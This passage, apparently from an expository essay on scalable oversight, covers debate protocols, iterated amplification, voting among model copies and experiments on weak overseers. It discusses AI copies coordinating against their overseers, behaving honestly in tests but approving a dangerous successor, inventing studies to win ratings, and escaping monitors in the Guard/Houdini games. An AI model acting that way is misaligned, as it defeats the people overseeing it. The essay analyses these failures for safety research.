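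The original theorem treats the judge as a procedure $v$ whose running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters take turns making arguments $c_1, c_2, \dots, c_{2n}$ about a question $x$. The right answer is "yes" if the first debater has a winning strategy:

$$\exists c_1\,\forall c_2\,\exists c_3 \cdots \forall c_{2n}:\; v(x, c_1, \dots, c_{2n}) = \text{yes}.$$

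In words, there is an opening argument for which every reply from the opponent has an answer, and so on until the judge says yes. With one argument and no reply, the judge can settle the problems in the class NP, whose "yes" answers have short proofs. If the number of rounds can also grow polynomially with the size of the problem, debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

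The judge needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that the problems a judge can decide by reading $O(\log n)$ bits, where $n$ is the length of the input and $O$ ignores constant factors, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class than PSPACE. Their method uses cross-examination, in which Alice writes down every step of a computation, Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. For a circuit of $s$ logic gates, the judge reads at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, which identify the gate Bob means and give its claimed output and two inputs. For a million gates, that is 23 bits.

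These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so an honest Bob always finds the wrong step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed that assumption for the honest side. They represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions and whose workings nobody can inspect. Suppose a procedure that consults the oracle solves a problem in $T$ steps using $S$ units of memory. Then there is a debate in which

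- an honest debater needs $O(T \log T)$ steps,
- the judge needs $O(S \log T)$ steps, and
- the judge consults the oracle a constant number of times, however long the procedure is.

The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Another version of the result covers human judgements that vary at random. However, the debaters must be able to write out an entire argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. For the pesticide report, this would mean spelling out every inference from every study. Because the oracle determines what counts as correct, the theorem does not protect against a person who is consistently wrong about the one step they are asked to check.

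### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Alice would have much less work to do if she broke her claim into a few sub-claims and spelled out only the one that Bob challenged. This approach has a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after dishonest debaters in experiments had discovered it.

In the standard example, Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is in fact the product of two primes. She divides its possible factors, up to its square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false. But to know which one, he would have to find a factor, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently. He has to guess, and nine times out of ten he picks a true claim. If he picks the false one, Alice divides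 that range into ten more, and he has to guess again. After $d$ rounds, the chance that he has picked the false claim every time is $10^{-d}$. Otherwise, the judge sees Alice defend a true claim and declares her the winner.

This problem is worse than concealment because Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so an overseer who could read all of both debaters' thoughts still wouldn't find it.

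*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has Bob give a probability for each of Alice's sub-claims instead of finding the false one. Alice then has to pick a sub-claim where his probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. In the example, Bob can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. If Alice bets that a claim is likelier than that, she gains 0.1 when it is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Since she can't tell the ranges apart, she gains nothing on average. Not knowing where the flaw is now puts Alice at a disadvantage, rather than Bob as in the older form of debate.

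An honest Alice must still be able to win when she is right, which requires her argument to be stable. Suppose each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\delta$. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\delta$, the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most $\rho\delta$. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works and the conclusion is that most of them do, $\rho$ is 4. If the conclusion needs all of $q$ sub-claims to be true, $\rho$ is $q$, because small chances of error in each can add up to a large chance that at least one is wrong.

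The main guarantee applies when Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best response to it. Let $d$ be the number of levels of sub-claims. Suppose that Alice can correctly answer every sub-claim that might arise on all but a fraction $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions, and that her argument is $\rho$-stable on all but the same fraction. Then at every approximate equilibrium, she correctly answers a fraction greater than $1 - 5\varepsilon$ of questions.

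These conditions are demanding. With $\rho = 4$, three levels and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, each condition may fail on at most one question in 25,600 for the guarantee of 95% accuracy to hold. The bound on Bob's computation also contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is more than a billion for ten sub-claims, so Alice has to use very few at a time.

Bob can beat a false argument whether or not it is stable. But an honest Alice may lose with a correct argument if every step is necessary, as in many mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol cannot be used to tell true conclusions from false ones when the argument is unstable. Defining stability with conditional probabilities had caused an error in the main theorem, which a revision corrected in July 2026.

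After that correction, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduced a simpler protocol. Alice states which of her sub-claims are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support some method, when in fact no more than half do. She must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers as supportive, so checking a random paper from those she calls supportive exposes her at least a quarter of the time. If she says instead that 50 of 99 papers support the method, a single error would overturn the conclusion that most do, and Bob can object to the argument itself.

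In general, if the sensitivity at each of the $d$ levels is at most $\rho$, a false answer loses with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$, whatever Alice does. With 99 sub-claims per claim, three levels and $\rho = 4$, the bound is 1 in 64. About 290 repetitions, each requiring at most one human judgement, would catch her with 99% probability, whereas checking every claim at the bottom would take 970,299 judgements.

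The new protocol covers the same problems as the 2025 one but has stronger guarantees. They hold for each question, whereas the earlier guarantee was an average over many questions. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, so Bob's strategy no longer has to be tailored to Alice's. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box. A checker who is right with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ needs at least $(1-2\varepsilon)\rho^d$ judgements when every level of the argument has sensitivity $\rho$ or more. Where every step matters, $\rho$ equals the number of sub-claims, and the checker needs nearly as many judgements as checking everything would take.

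For the toxicologist, this suggests that debate should work much better on a claim like "most good studies find harm at this dose" than on one that rests on a chain of twelve inferences that all have to hold. Rephrasing an argument to rest on redundant evidence may help. But some true conclusions have no redundant evidence, and a hybrid that relied on these protocols would have to leave them unconfirmed.

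### Doing without an honest debater

Every debate theorem assumes that one debater plays the honest strategy. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, find this assumption particularly worrying because training might not make either AI truthful. They also object to the assumption that the two AIs are equally able. In their alternative, a single untrusted AI proves to the judge that it carried out a computation correctly.

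This can work if the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same when up to some fraction $\varepsilon$ of the human judgements behind it change. To get a false result, the AI must then have misreported more than that fraction. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, checking 300 reported judgements at random will find a false one about 95% of the time. The rest of the proof shows that the AI combined the judgements correctly. Not every computation that relies on human judgement is robust, since a result may depend on each of a million judgements being right.

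A person who controls the machine an AI runs on has a further advantage, because they can rewind the AI. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) save the AI's state, ask it a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The AI cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first, because it has no memory of the first. The method needs about $1/\varepsilon$ human judgements, and even an AI with unlimited computing power can pass off a false result at most a third of the time. Repeating the check lowers that figure. In a test where a simple image classifier stood in for the human judge, the method consulted the classifier a median of about 76 times, even for a computation that used it 67 million times. The method fails if the AI can keep notes where rewinding does not erase them.

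A hybrid could easily adopt rewinding, and the toxicologist could use it to question a copy of the AI about its report. But these proofs apply to computations that somebody has already fully specified. They could show that an AI followed a given procedure for reviewing studies, but not whether the procedure was good or whether the AI knew of a study that the procedure missed.

### Learning to debate honestly

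The debate theorems show that an honest strategy can win, but training also has to find that strategy. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier work mostly ignored this problem. They also think an AI's main advantage over people is more likely to come from having learned facts about the world that people haven't than from the raw computing power that the theorems assume. If so, overseers face the same obstacle that undermines Christiano's positive case, and complexity classes such as PSPACE don't measure the AI's main advantage.

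In this model, the debaters do not know the judge's standards at first. They debate a series of questions and see only the judge's verdict on each debate, never the correct answer. For some problems, debaters who oppose each other cannot learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. This is awkward because the AIs were made to compete to avoid relying on their good faith.

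A judge's mistakes can also lead the AI to make many more of its own. In ordinary online learning, where a learner makes a prediction and then sees the answer, its error rate can eventually fall to about the error rate of those answers. For debate, Lechner and colleagues found that for every constant $d$ above 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes only $d$ mistakes if the judge is always right, but at least on the order of $dk$ if the judge is wrong $k$ times. A judge who is wrong in 1% of debates could therefore leave the AI wrong on a much larger share of questions, however long training continues. These are worst cases constructed for the proof, and the effect may be smaller in debates about toxicology. But the theory so far doesn't guarantee that a hybrid with a low error rate will train a component with a low error rate.

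## Theory: supervisors built from the models they supervise

A component that develops a fault in training does more damage if it later supervises other components. In Christiano's scheme, iterated distillation and amplification, every new model becomes a supervisor, because it joins the team that trains the next one. So for the scheme to work, the team must reach good verdicts despite its components' faults, and training on those verdicts must produce an aligned successor.

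### The loop

In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Cotra presents the scheme as a way around a trade-off between capability and safety. If developers reward an AI for results and let it find its own methods, it may far surpass people, but the reward will leave out some of what people care about. If they instead train it to do only what a person would do, it is less risky but limited to roughly human ability. Christiano proposes keeping this second kind of training and making the trainer more capable each round.

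In Cotra's example, a person $H$ trains a model to work as a personal assistant in the way $H$ would. $H$ then asks one copy to schedule a client's meetings, another to order lunch and a third to balance the budget, and combines their answers. This team is slower and more expensive than a single copy but makes better decisions. It trains a second model to reach similar decisions quickly, $H$ starts working with copies of that model, and the process repeats:

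```
A = Distill(H)              # the person trains a first assistant
repeat:
    team = Amplify(H, A)    # the person works with many copies of it
    A = Distill(team)       # the team trains the next assistant
```

Cotra's own pseudocode starts with a random model. A commenter pointed out that this amounts to the same thing, because $H$ can ignore useless assistants in the first round.

*Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2019) gives an example of a person and a model together answering a question that the model can't answer alone. The model doesn't know whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. The person asks it how to measure solubility, then how much of each dissolves in a litre. The model answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, so the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano,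 Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the general method as building a training signal for hard problems from solutions to easier ones.

Cotra gives two conditions for this process to produce aligned and highly capable models. First, distillation and amplification must both preserve alignment. Second, some people must have enough general ability that, with assistants as intelligent as themselves and unlimited time and memory, they could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could. Cotra thinks these conditions are necessary but probably not sufficient.

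### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) compares the scheme to DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. For each move, the program uses the network to guide a search of 1,600 steps, which usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusts the network to predict what the search will choose. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats until searching no longer changes the network's choices.

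In AlphaGo Zero, the search corresponds to amplification, and training the network to predict the search's result corresponds to distillation. *fig's shortform*, which corrects details of Christiano's description, points out that AlphaGo Zero started from random play, so this loop produced all of its skill.

We can learn much less about alignment from the comparison. A game of Go has a winner even when both sides play badly, so the result can correct a network and a search that have come to agree on bad moves. A toxicologist and a team of AI copies have no such result to check their report against. Christiano accepted in a comment that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than amplification in general.

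Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, points out that people often measure a Go program's success on a single axis, without distinguishing alignment from capability. On that measure, a search that makes the program better at winning cannot make it less aligned. An AI that acts in the world, however, can become more capable but less aligned. Christiano thought that using AlphaGo Zero's kind of search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but hoped that letting an aligned model "think longer" might.

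### Why the supervisor stays ahead

The argument that the team can always supervise the next model is an induction. Treat capability as a single number $c$. Let $A_t$ be the model after round $t$ and $T_t$ the team that $H$ forms with copies of it. Suppose working as a team adds $a$ to the model's capability, and training a fast model on the team's judgements loses $d$:

$$c(T_t) = c(A_t) + a, \qquad c(A_{t+1}) = c(T_t) - d.$$

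If $d$ is positive but smaller than $a$, then

$$c(A_t) < c(A_{t+1}) < c(T_t).$$

Each model is more capable than the previous one, but less capable than the team that trained it. The first model is also less capable than its trainer, $H$, if some ability is lost in that training. So in every round the supervisor is more capable than the model it trains, even after the models surpass $H$.

With $a = 10$ and $d = 3$, each model improves by 7 and the team stays 3 ahead of the model it trains. The team's lead equals $d$, the ability that distillation loses. If distillation were perfect, each model would improve by the full 10, but the team would have no lead. If training lets a model surpass its teacher, $d$ is negative and the team falls behind. A new team built from that model may be ahead of it, but that team did not supervise the model's training.

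A single number for overall ability also obscures gaps in particular skills. Christiano counts one system as at least as good as another only if people would be at least as happy with it in every situation they expect to arise. By that definition, it is possible that neither of two systems is at least as good as the other. A team could know far more toxicology than the model it trains and still be worse at noticing one kind of misleading graph. Even a team that is better at everything needs informed oversight, because the model may have information that the team lacks.

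Developers could train one model continuously and have it assist its own supervisor, which would avoid the need to train a long series of models. Christiano warned that the model might then distort its supervisor's scores in a way that rewards further distortion. The induction avoids this problem by having an older model help supervise the new one.

### Imitating the team or earning its approval

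*A space of proposals for building safe advanced AI* lists several ways to train the next model, which could imitate the team, seek the team's approval, maximise a reward function the team specifies, or learn to win debates. The choice between imitation and reward matters most for the induction.

A commenter on Cotra's summary explained the appeal of imitation with an example. Suppose each team is one person with two copies of the latest model, and the initial model is useless. The first trained model imitates one person, the second imitates a group of three, and the $n$th imitates a group of $2^n - 1$. After 33 rounds, the group has about 8.6 billion people. If the imitation were perfect, the model would do only what this group would have done.

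Training with reward removes that limit. Suppose the toxicologist's team cites only real studies but sometimes fails to notice an invented one. A model trained to imitate the team will cite real studies, but a model trained to get high ratings from the team may learn to make studies up. Copies of this second model then join the team that rates the next model.

Random mistakes by the team do less harm when a model is trained with the team's ratings as reward than when it is trained to imitate the team. If ratings run from 0 to 1 and the team gives an arbitrary rating 1% of the time, an action's average rating changes by at most 0.01, so the model should still avoid actions that the team usually rates very low. If the team instead makes bad decisions 1% of the time, a perfect imitator would make them equally often. The advantage of reward disappears if the model can cause the team's mistakes.

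Rating each step for how reasonable it looks may also go wrong. Another commenter compared an AI trained this way to a villain who creates a public threat in order to be seen defeating it. Christiano suggested rating a step by how much it improves the situation. If $V(s)$ is a person's judgement of how good a situation $s$ is, the total over $n$ steps is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[V(s_i)-V(s_{i-1})\big] = V(s_n)-V(s_0).$$

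The AI then gains nothing overall by creating a threat and removing it. But it is now trying to make the final situation look as good as possible, which cautious training was meant to avoid. Christiano thought this was acceptable over short periods.

Yudkowsky argued that imitating someone exactly is generally harder than outperforming them. For instance, beating the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku is easier than playing so much like him that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. Yudkowsky also worried about small errors in the imitation, because an AI that people can't tell from a human could still have any dangerous property that people can't detect. Similarly, a copy of a toxicology report with one misplaced decimal point is nearly identical to the original text but could recommend a lethal dose.

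Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he was not relying on it. He wanted imperfect copies whose mistakes made them less competent without giving them harmful aims. A faithful copy will also do whatever the team does, so if the team looks for the answer that people will rate highest, the copy will too.

### Aligned parts and an aligned whole

Yudkowsky's other objection concerns the team itself. In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent replies by following written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. Searle argued that the system does not understand Chinese. Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson, that a system can understand something that none of its parts does. For example, the person's taste in food has no influence on a restaurant order that the system produces in Chinese.

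The same could happen to good intentions. Suppose thousands of kind people each operate one step of a machine without knowing what it computes. Their kindness would not make the machine kind. Letting them depart from the rules would not help, since they would not know when to do so.

Yudkowsky imagined assistants who start out knowing only arithmetic and each work for one day, which is long enough to learn algebra. He asked how they could together invent an advanced method for training neural networks, and thought they could do it only by operating a powerful AI that they did not understand. Christiano had raised a similar case, in which people who have never encountered calculus have to write a textbook on general relativity, each working for one day. Perhaps none of them could understand the theory in a day, yet together they would have to write correct sentences about it. He called this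 "a hard problem".

Christiano replied that misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures, and that he had never argued that a system made of aligned neurons is aligned. He wanted to build weak agents with no problematic optimisation, combine them in a way that adds capability but no such optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents could together carry out unaligned optimisation, and that the scheme would fail if they did.

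Suppose a team produces 1,048,576 drafts of the pesticide report and holds a knockout tournament. In each match, one copy of a model reads two drafts and picks the one it finds more convincing. After 20 rounds, one draft is left. Every copy judged honestly and read only two drafts at a time, but the team has selected the most convincing of a million drafts. That draft may have won because it contains a mistake that the copies find persuasive.

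This example supports Christiano's diagnosis, because the problem comes from the selection, and someone who understood the danger could ban such tournaments. It also supports Yudkowsky, because none of the copies could have noticed the problem from its own match, and in a more complicated procedure the person in charge might miss the selection too. Banning every search of this kind would also make the team less capable.

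Christiano thought the disagreement was about whether people can break hard intellectual work into parts without relying on dangerous searches, and he hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks. According to *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, no existing theoretical model of agents implied that an idealised version of the scheme, a vast tree of people consulting one another, would work.

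### What it means to stay aligned

Stuart Armstrong doubted that the scheme's central promise made sense. In *ALBA*, a post named after an earlier version of Christiano's scheme, he imagines a reward $r$ that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and a few unusual ones. If the people who start the process don't test more exotic cases, they can at best hope that each round brings the AI's reward closer to $r$. Eventually, one agent becomes powerful enough to take over, and it then creates extraordinary circumstances in which maximising $r$ is probably disastrous for people.

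No agent's goal changed when the disaster happened. Armstrong says that the process went wrong in one sense at the last agent, in another at an early one, and in a third with the person who started it. He concludes that "aligned" has no meaning separate from how capable an agent is.

In the discussion of *ALBA*, Christiano replied that an aligned agent tries its best to do what people want, whatever its ability. If people can see that maximising $r$ would be against their interests, he argued, an agent that gives its successor this goal is not doing its best for them. An agent might still choose that goal because it does not know how to specify a better one, but he regarded this as a separate problem. Another participant answered that people would probably not notice the conflict until they felt the effects.

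Another reply was that Armstrong had misunderstood the training. In ALBA, each agent seeks the best immediate rating for its next action, without planning for future ratings. Its ability to plan therefore comes from the ratings, so it should be incompetent in extraordinary circumstances that the raters do not understand. This is reassuring only if the agent's skills are limited to what its supervisors understand, but a model might learn general planning skills from ordinary cases and apply them in extraordinary ones.

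Under Christiano's definition, a model can stay aligned while becoming more capable, but developers still have to find out whether it meets the definition. An agent that is trying to help and an agent that is maximising $r$ may behave identically in ordinary circumstances, so a developer who tests only those circumstances could pass every model in Armstrong's story. Any probability that a round preserves alignment has to cover the cases a model might meet later, including those nobody has thought to test.

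### How faults accumulate

Suppose each round has a 99% chance of preserving alignment if all earlier rounds have done so. The chance that fifty rounds all preserve it is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61.$$

To reach 95%, each round could fail only about one time in a thousand.

The calculation assumes the same risk in every round. If the 1% mainly reflects doubt about whether the method works at all, early successes are evidence that later rounds will succeed, and the overall chance of success could be close to 99%. However, later models are more capable and meet harder cases, so their risk could be higher.

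The calculation also assumes that nobody repairs a fault. If each round has a 10% chance of correcting an earlier failure, the chance that the model is aligned after fifty rounds rises to about 91%. Such repairs are plausible for an accidental misunderstanding, since $H$ is still on the team and may notice it, but much less plausible if the faulty model helps to conceal the problem.

Faults can also accumulate within a round. Suppose a team consults ten copies on different parts of a question, and a serious fault in any one answer spoils the result. If each copy has a 1% chance of such a fault, the result is bad with probability $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%. If the next model is only as reliable as that team and works in another team of ten, the fault rate rises again. Starting from a fault rate of one in a million per copy, the sixth team would be wrong about 63% of the time.

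### Voting by copies that share faults

One remedy, which Christiano proposed, is to have several copies do the same work and vote on the result. Suppose three voters each err 10% of the time, independently. The majority errs if exactly two do or all three do:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028.$$

Voting has cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Now suppose all three voters share half of their errors. On 5% of items, all of them are wrong. On the remaining 95%, each errs independently with probability $q$, where $0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10$, so $q \approx 0.053$. The majority's error rate is then

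$$0.05 + 0.95\,\big[3q^2(1-q) + q^3\big] \approx 0.058.$$

Adding more voters with the same shared errors could reduce this 5.8% to 5%, but no further.

This difference can decide whether the scheme works. Suppose each copy has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of making a serious fault. A team that depends on ten copies is wrong with probability about $10\varepsilon$. If three such teams vote independently, the majority is wrong with probability about $3(10\varepsilon)^2 = 300\varepsilon^2$, which is smaller than $\varepsilon$ if $\varepsilon$ is below 1 in 300. The first round therefore reduces a fault rate of 0.1% to about 0.03%, and later rounds reduce it further, but a fault rate of 1% rises to about 2.6% in the first round.

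But if the three teams share half of their faults, a fault rate of at least $5\varepsilon$ remains after the vote. The rate then grows about fivefold each round while it is small, however low it was at the start. In this example, voting can prevent that growth only if the teams share less than a tenth of their faults. For teams that depend on $k$ copies, the limit is about one in $k$, so dividing work among more copies makes shared faults more dangerous.

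Voting also works only if the voters can compare answers. Christiano imagined 99 good answers and one bad one, with each agent picking at random. If agents with different good answers cannot recognise each other's answers as good, a vote cannot reduce the 1% error rate. He assumed that the agents had roughly equal abilities, since one much more capable agent could persuade the others to accept a subtle mistake.

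Copies with the same weights are especially likely to share faults. Given the same question and no randomness, they produce the same answer, so polling several of them is no more informative than asking one. Models with different weights may still have learned the same false claim from the same data. In Christiano's scheme, each model also learns from a team that includes its predecessor, so an older model checking a newer one may not catch a fault the newer one inherited.

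*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about safety techniques. Developers often combine several techniques in the hope that one will work if another fails, but how much protection this gives depends on how strongly the techniques' failures are correlated. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies this point to plans in which people and models jointly assess a successor model's safety. Its example is a set of ten papers that each give evidence that the new model is not scheming. Together the papers look convincing, but if all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI agents behave, the risk is much higher than it appears.

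Bowkis and colleagues warn that checking the papers in pairs may not reveal the problem. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of serious faults, and a faulty model gets through only if all three miss its fault. If they miss faults independently, 0.1% of faulty models get through. But they could instead all miss the same 1% of faults, and each miss another 9% that the other two catch. Any two reviewers would then both miss 1% of faults, just as two independent reviewers would, but 1% of faulty models would get through, ten times as many as with three independent reviewers.

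The debate and amplification protocols that Bowkis and colleagues discuss do not solve this problem. They help people judge the parts of an argument but depend on those judgements being straightforward to combine.

### If the copies coordinate

Coordinated voters can do worse than voters who merely share faults. Suppose three voters are each still wrong on 10% of items, but they coordinate so that each of the three possible pairs is wrong together on a different 5%. The majority is then wrong on 15% of items, which makes the vote less accurate than any single voter.

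The voting models could also choose which items to get wrong. If they answer honestly in tests but later approve a dangerous successor, a developer can learn little from their past error rate. The calculation over fifty rounds has the same problem, because models that protect each other's faults might never repair them and could deliberately pass them on. The induction therefore requires that the components do not coordinate against the people they serve, and greater capability does not ensure this.

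Giving the person a veto limits the damage but does not restore the team's advantage. If the copies agree to approve every report, a bad report gets through whenever the toxicologist misses the problem without their help. The team then supervises no better than the toxicologist alone, and may do worse if the copies also supply misleading evidence.

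## Experiments with models alone

The first test of amplification, by Christiano and colleagues in 2018, involved no people. They trained a model on answers from a team of its own copies, using five kinds of puzzle that a computer can solve exactly. In one, the model gets a rule that sends each of 64 items to another, and must find where an item ends up after many applications of the rule. In another, it must find the shortest route between two points in a network. The other three involve working through a chain of definitions, adding up a function's values over inputs that match a pattern, and finding which of several tree-shaped networks a point belongs to.

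To find where item $x$ ends up after 30 steps, the team uses the fact that

$$\sigma^{30}(x) = \sigma^{15}\big(\sigma^{15}(x)\big).$$

The team answers a 30-step question by asking one copy of the model where $x$ is after 15 steps, then asking another where that item ends up after 15 more. The model trains on the team's answers until it can answer 30-step questions directly, which lets the team answer 60-step questions. Only the simplest lookups, such as where a single step leads, came with answers guaranteed to be right.

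A hand-written program took the person's place, choosing the sub-questions and combining the answers. A second model learned to imitate the program so that the researchers could consult it less often. They had to consult the program 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle, whereas ordinary supervised learning, which trains directly on correct answers, needed tens of millions of examples. The amplified model learned all five puzzles, at worst modestly more slowly than the supervised model, and used about twice as much computation per question. On the permutation puzzle, the team of program and model stayed more accurate than the model alone throughout training, as the induction requires.

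So the loop can work when someone knows how to split up the questions. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. The program always split its puzzles correctly, and nobody has a program like that for a toxicology report. The copies also had only ordinary errors to pass on, not hidden faults. Those errors accumulated a little, since the team was slightly less accurate on long questions than the model was on the shorter questions that the long ones depended on.

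### Later versions of the loop

Language models can now split problems themselves. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) trained a small model to call copies of itself on parts of a problem. The small model learned this from filtered attempts by a much larger model, so the experiment shows that a model can be taught to delegate, but not that it can improve by learning from its own team.

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) comes closer. A single model learns to split a task, solve the parts and judge the results. The model beat other recursive agents by an average of 5.38 points on one set of text-based tasks and 13.14 on another. Most of the gain came from training it to write good marking criteria, which also made it better at solving the parts. But a computer could check whether the whole task had succeeded, which gave the training a fixed standard that the toxicologist's team lacks.

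Even with an automatic check, the gains may not keep building. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) describes a loop in which a model trains on its own verified solutions to problems in a small programming language. Each round made the model more likely to succeed within a limited number of tries, but with enough tries the original model overtook the trained one in every run. The loop had made rare successes common without reaching problems that were beyond the original model. Christiano's scheme may do better because it uses delegation rather than repeated tries, but it still needs each round to add something new.

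*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most like a human-AI hybrid, with a weak model in the person's role. A strong model answers a question, the weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the weak model alone solved 40% at the first attempt, the strong model alone solved 71.7%, and the pair solved 75%, only two problems more than the strong model. The gain was larger on a test of following instructions, where the score rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. Both gains were measured against the strong model's first answer, so some of the improvement may have come from making a second attempt rather than from the criticism.

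Poor critiques could make the strong model do worse. Working alone, it got at least one right answer in four tries on 74.8% of a set of hard science questions. That share fell to 68.2% when the researchers deliberately reused a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to give, without a critique, the answer it would have given with one. This is close to amplification followed by distillation, and the model improved over successive rounds. But they kept a critique for training only if the revised answer matched a known correct answer, and a toxicologist who could check answers that way would not need the critic.

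### When the overseer is weaker

In Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, oversight is a contest between a Guard and a Houdini. The Guard is usually the less capable model and tries to catch the Houdini, which tries to escape its oversight. Each model gets an Elo rating, as chess players do, for each role in each game. If the ratings are $E_G$ and $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

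$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins one time in eleven. The researchers plotted these ratings against general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini 400 points above the Guard in general ability:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
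|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, find the player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

The debate figure looks much better than the others, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time.

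These estimates already allow for chains of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every link must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each link. Adding overseers helps only if catching a fault is easier than hiding it. Suppose general ability counts equally in both roles, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage in the game over a Houdini of the same general ability. A single Guard facing a Houdini 400 points more able then wins 50% of the time. If two links split the same gap, each Guard wins 76% of the time and the chain succeeds 58% of the time. A third link lowers that to 56%. If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, a single link succeeds 9% of the time and two links only 6%.

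A hybrid, by contrast, is supposed to start out more capable than the model it oversees. Engels and colleagues leave that case out because, they say, a trusted Guard stronger than the Houdini would make oversight unnecessary. That does not follow for a hybrid, which may be stronger than its component without being trustworthy or well informed. The success rates in the table are therefore not estimates for hybrids.

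The relation between general ability and skill at each game is more useful here, because it suggests how much an overseer would gain from extra capability. In Debate, more capable models made better judges but not more successful debaters. In Backdoor Code, more capable Guards were hardly better at finding faults, while more capable Houdinis won more often because they wrote more backdoors that worked, not because they hid them better. A hybrid whose advantage is general ability might therefore gain little as a code inspector. However, the researchers note that many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person, which contests between models can't measure.

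### Models that make the same mistakes

The toxicologist might try to avoid shared faults by having another company's model check the report. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how different such a model's mistakes are likely to be. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so their measure counts only the agreement beyond that:

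$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would if their mistakes were independent. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by their accuracy on multiple-choice questions, then compared each model with others in the same band from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The researchers could not establish why, though harder questions did not seem to explain much of the trend.

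All nine judge models also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from one of Meta's Llama models, even though the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% right, compared with 41%). A model marking a toxicology report written by a copy of itself is an extreme case of the same problem.

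Differences between models also helped in training. When a weak model labelled examples to train a stronger one, the stronger model improved more if the two had started out making different mistakes. On average, it ended up about three points more accurate than the weak model. This is useful for building capable models, but it is a problem for the induction, which requires each model to be less capable than the team that trained it.

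Evidence from 2026 puts numbers on what a panel of models is worth. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel carries roughly as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

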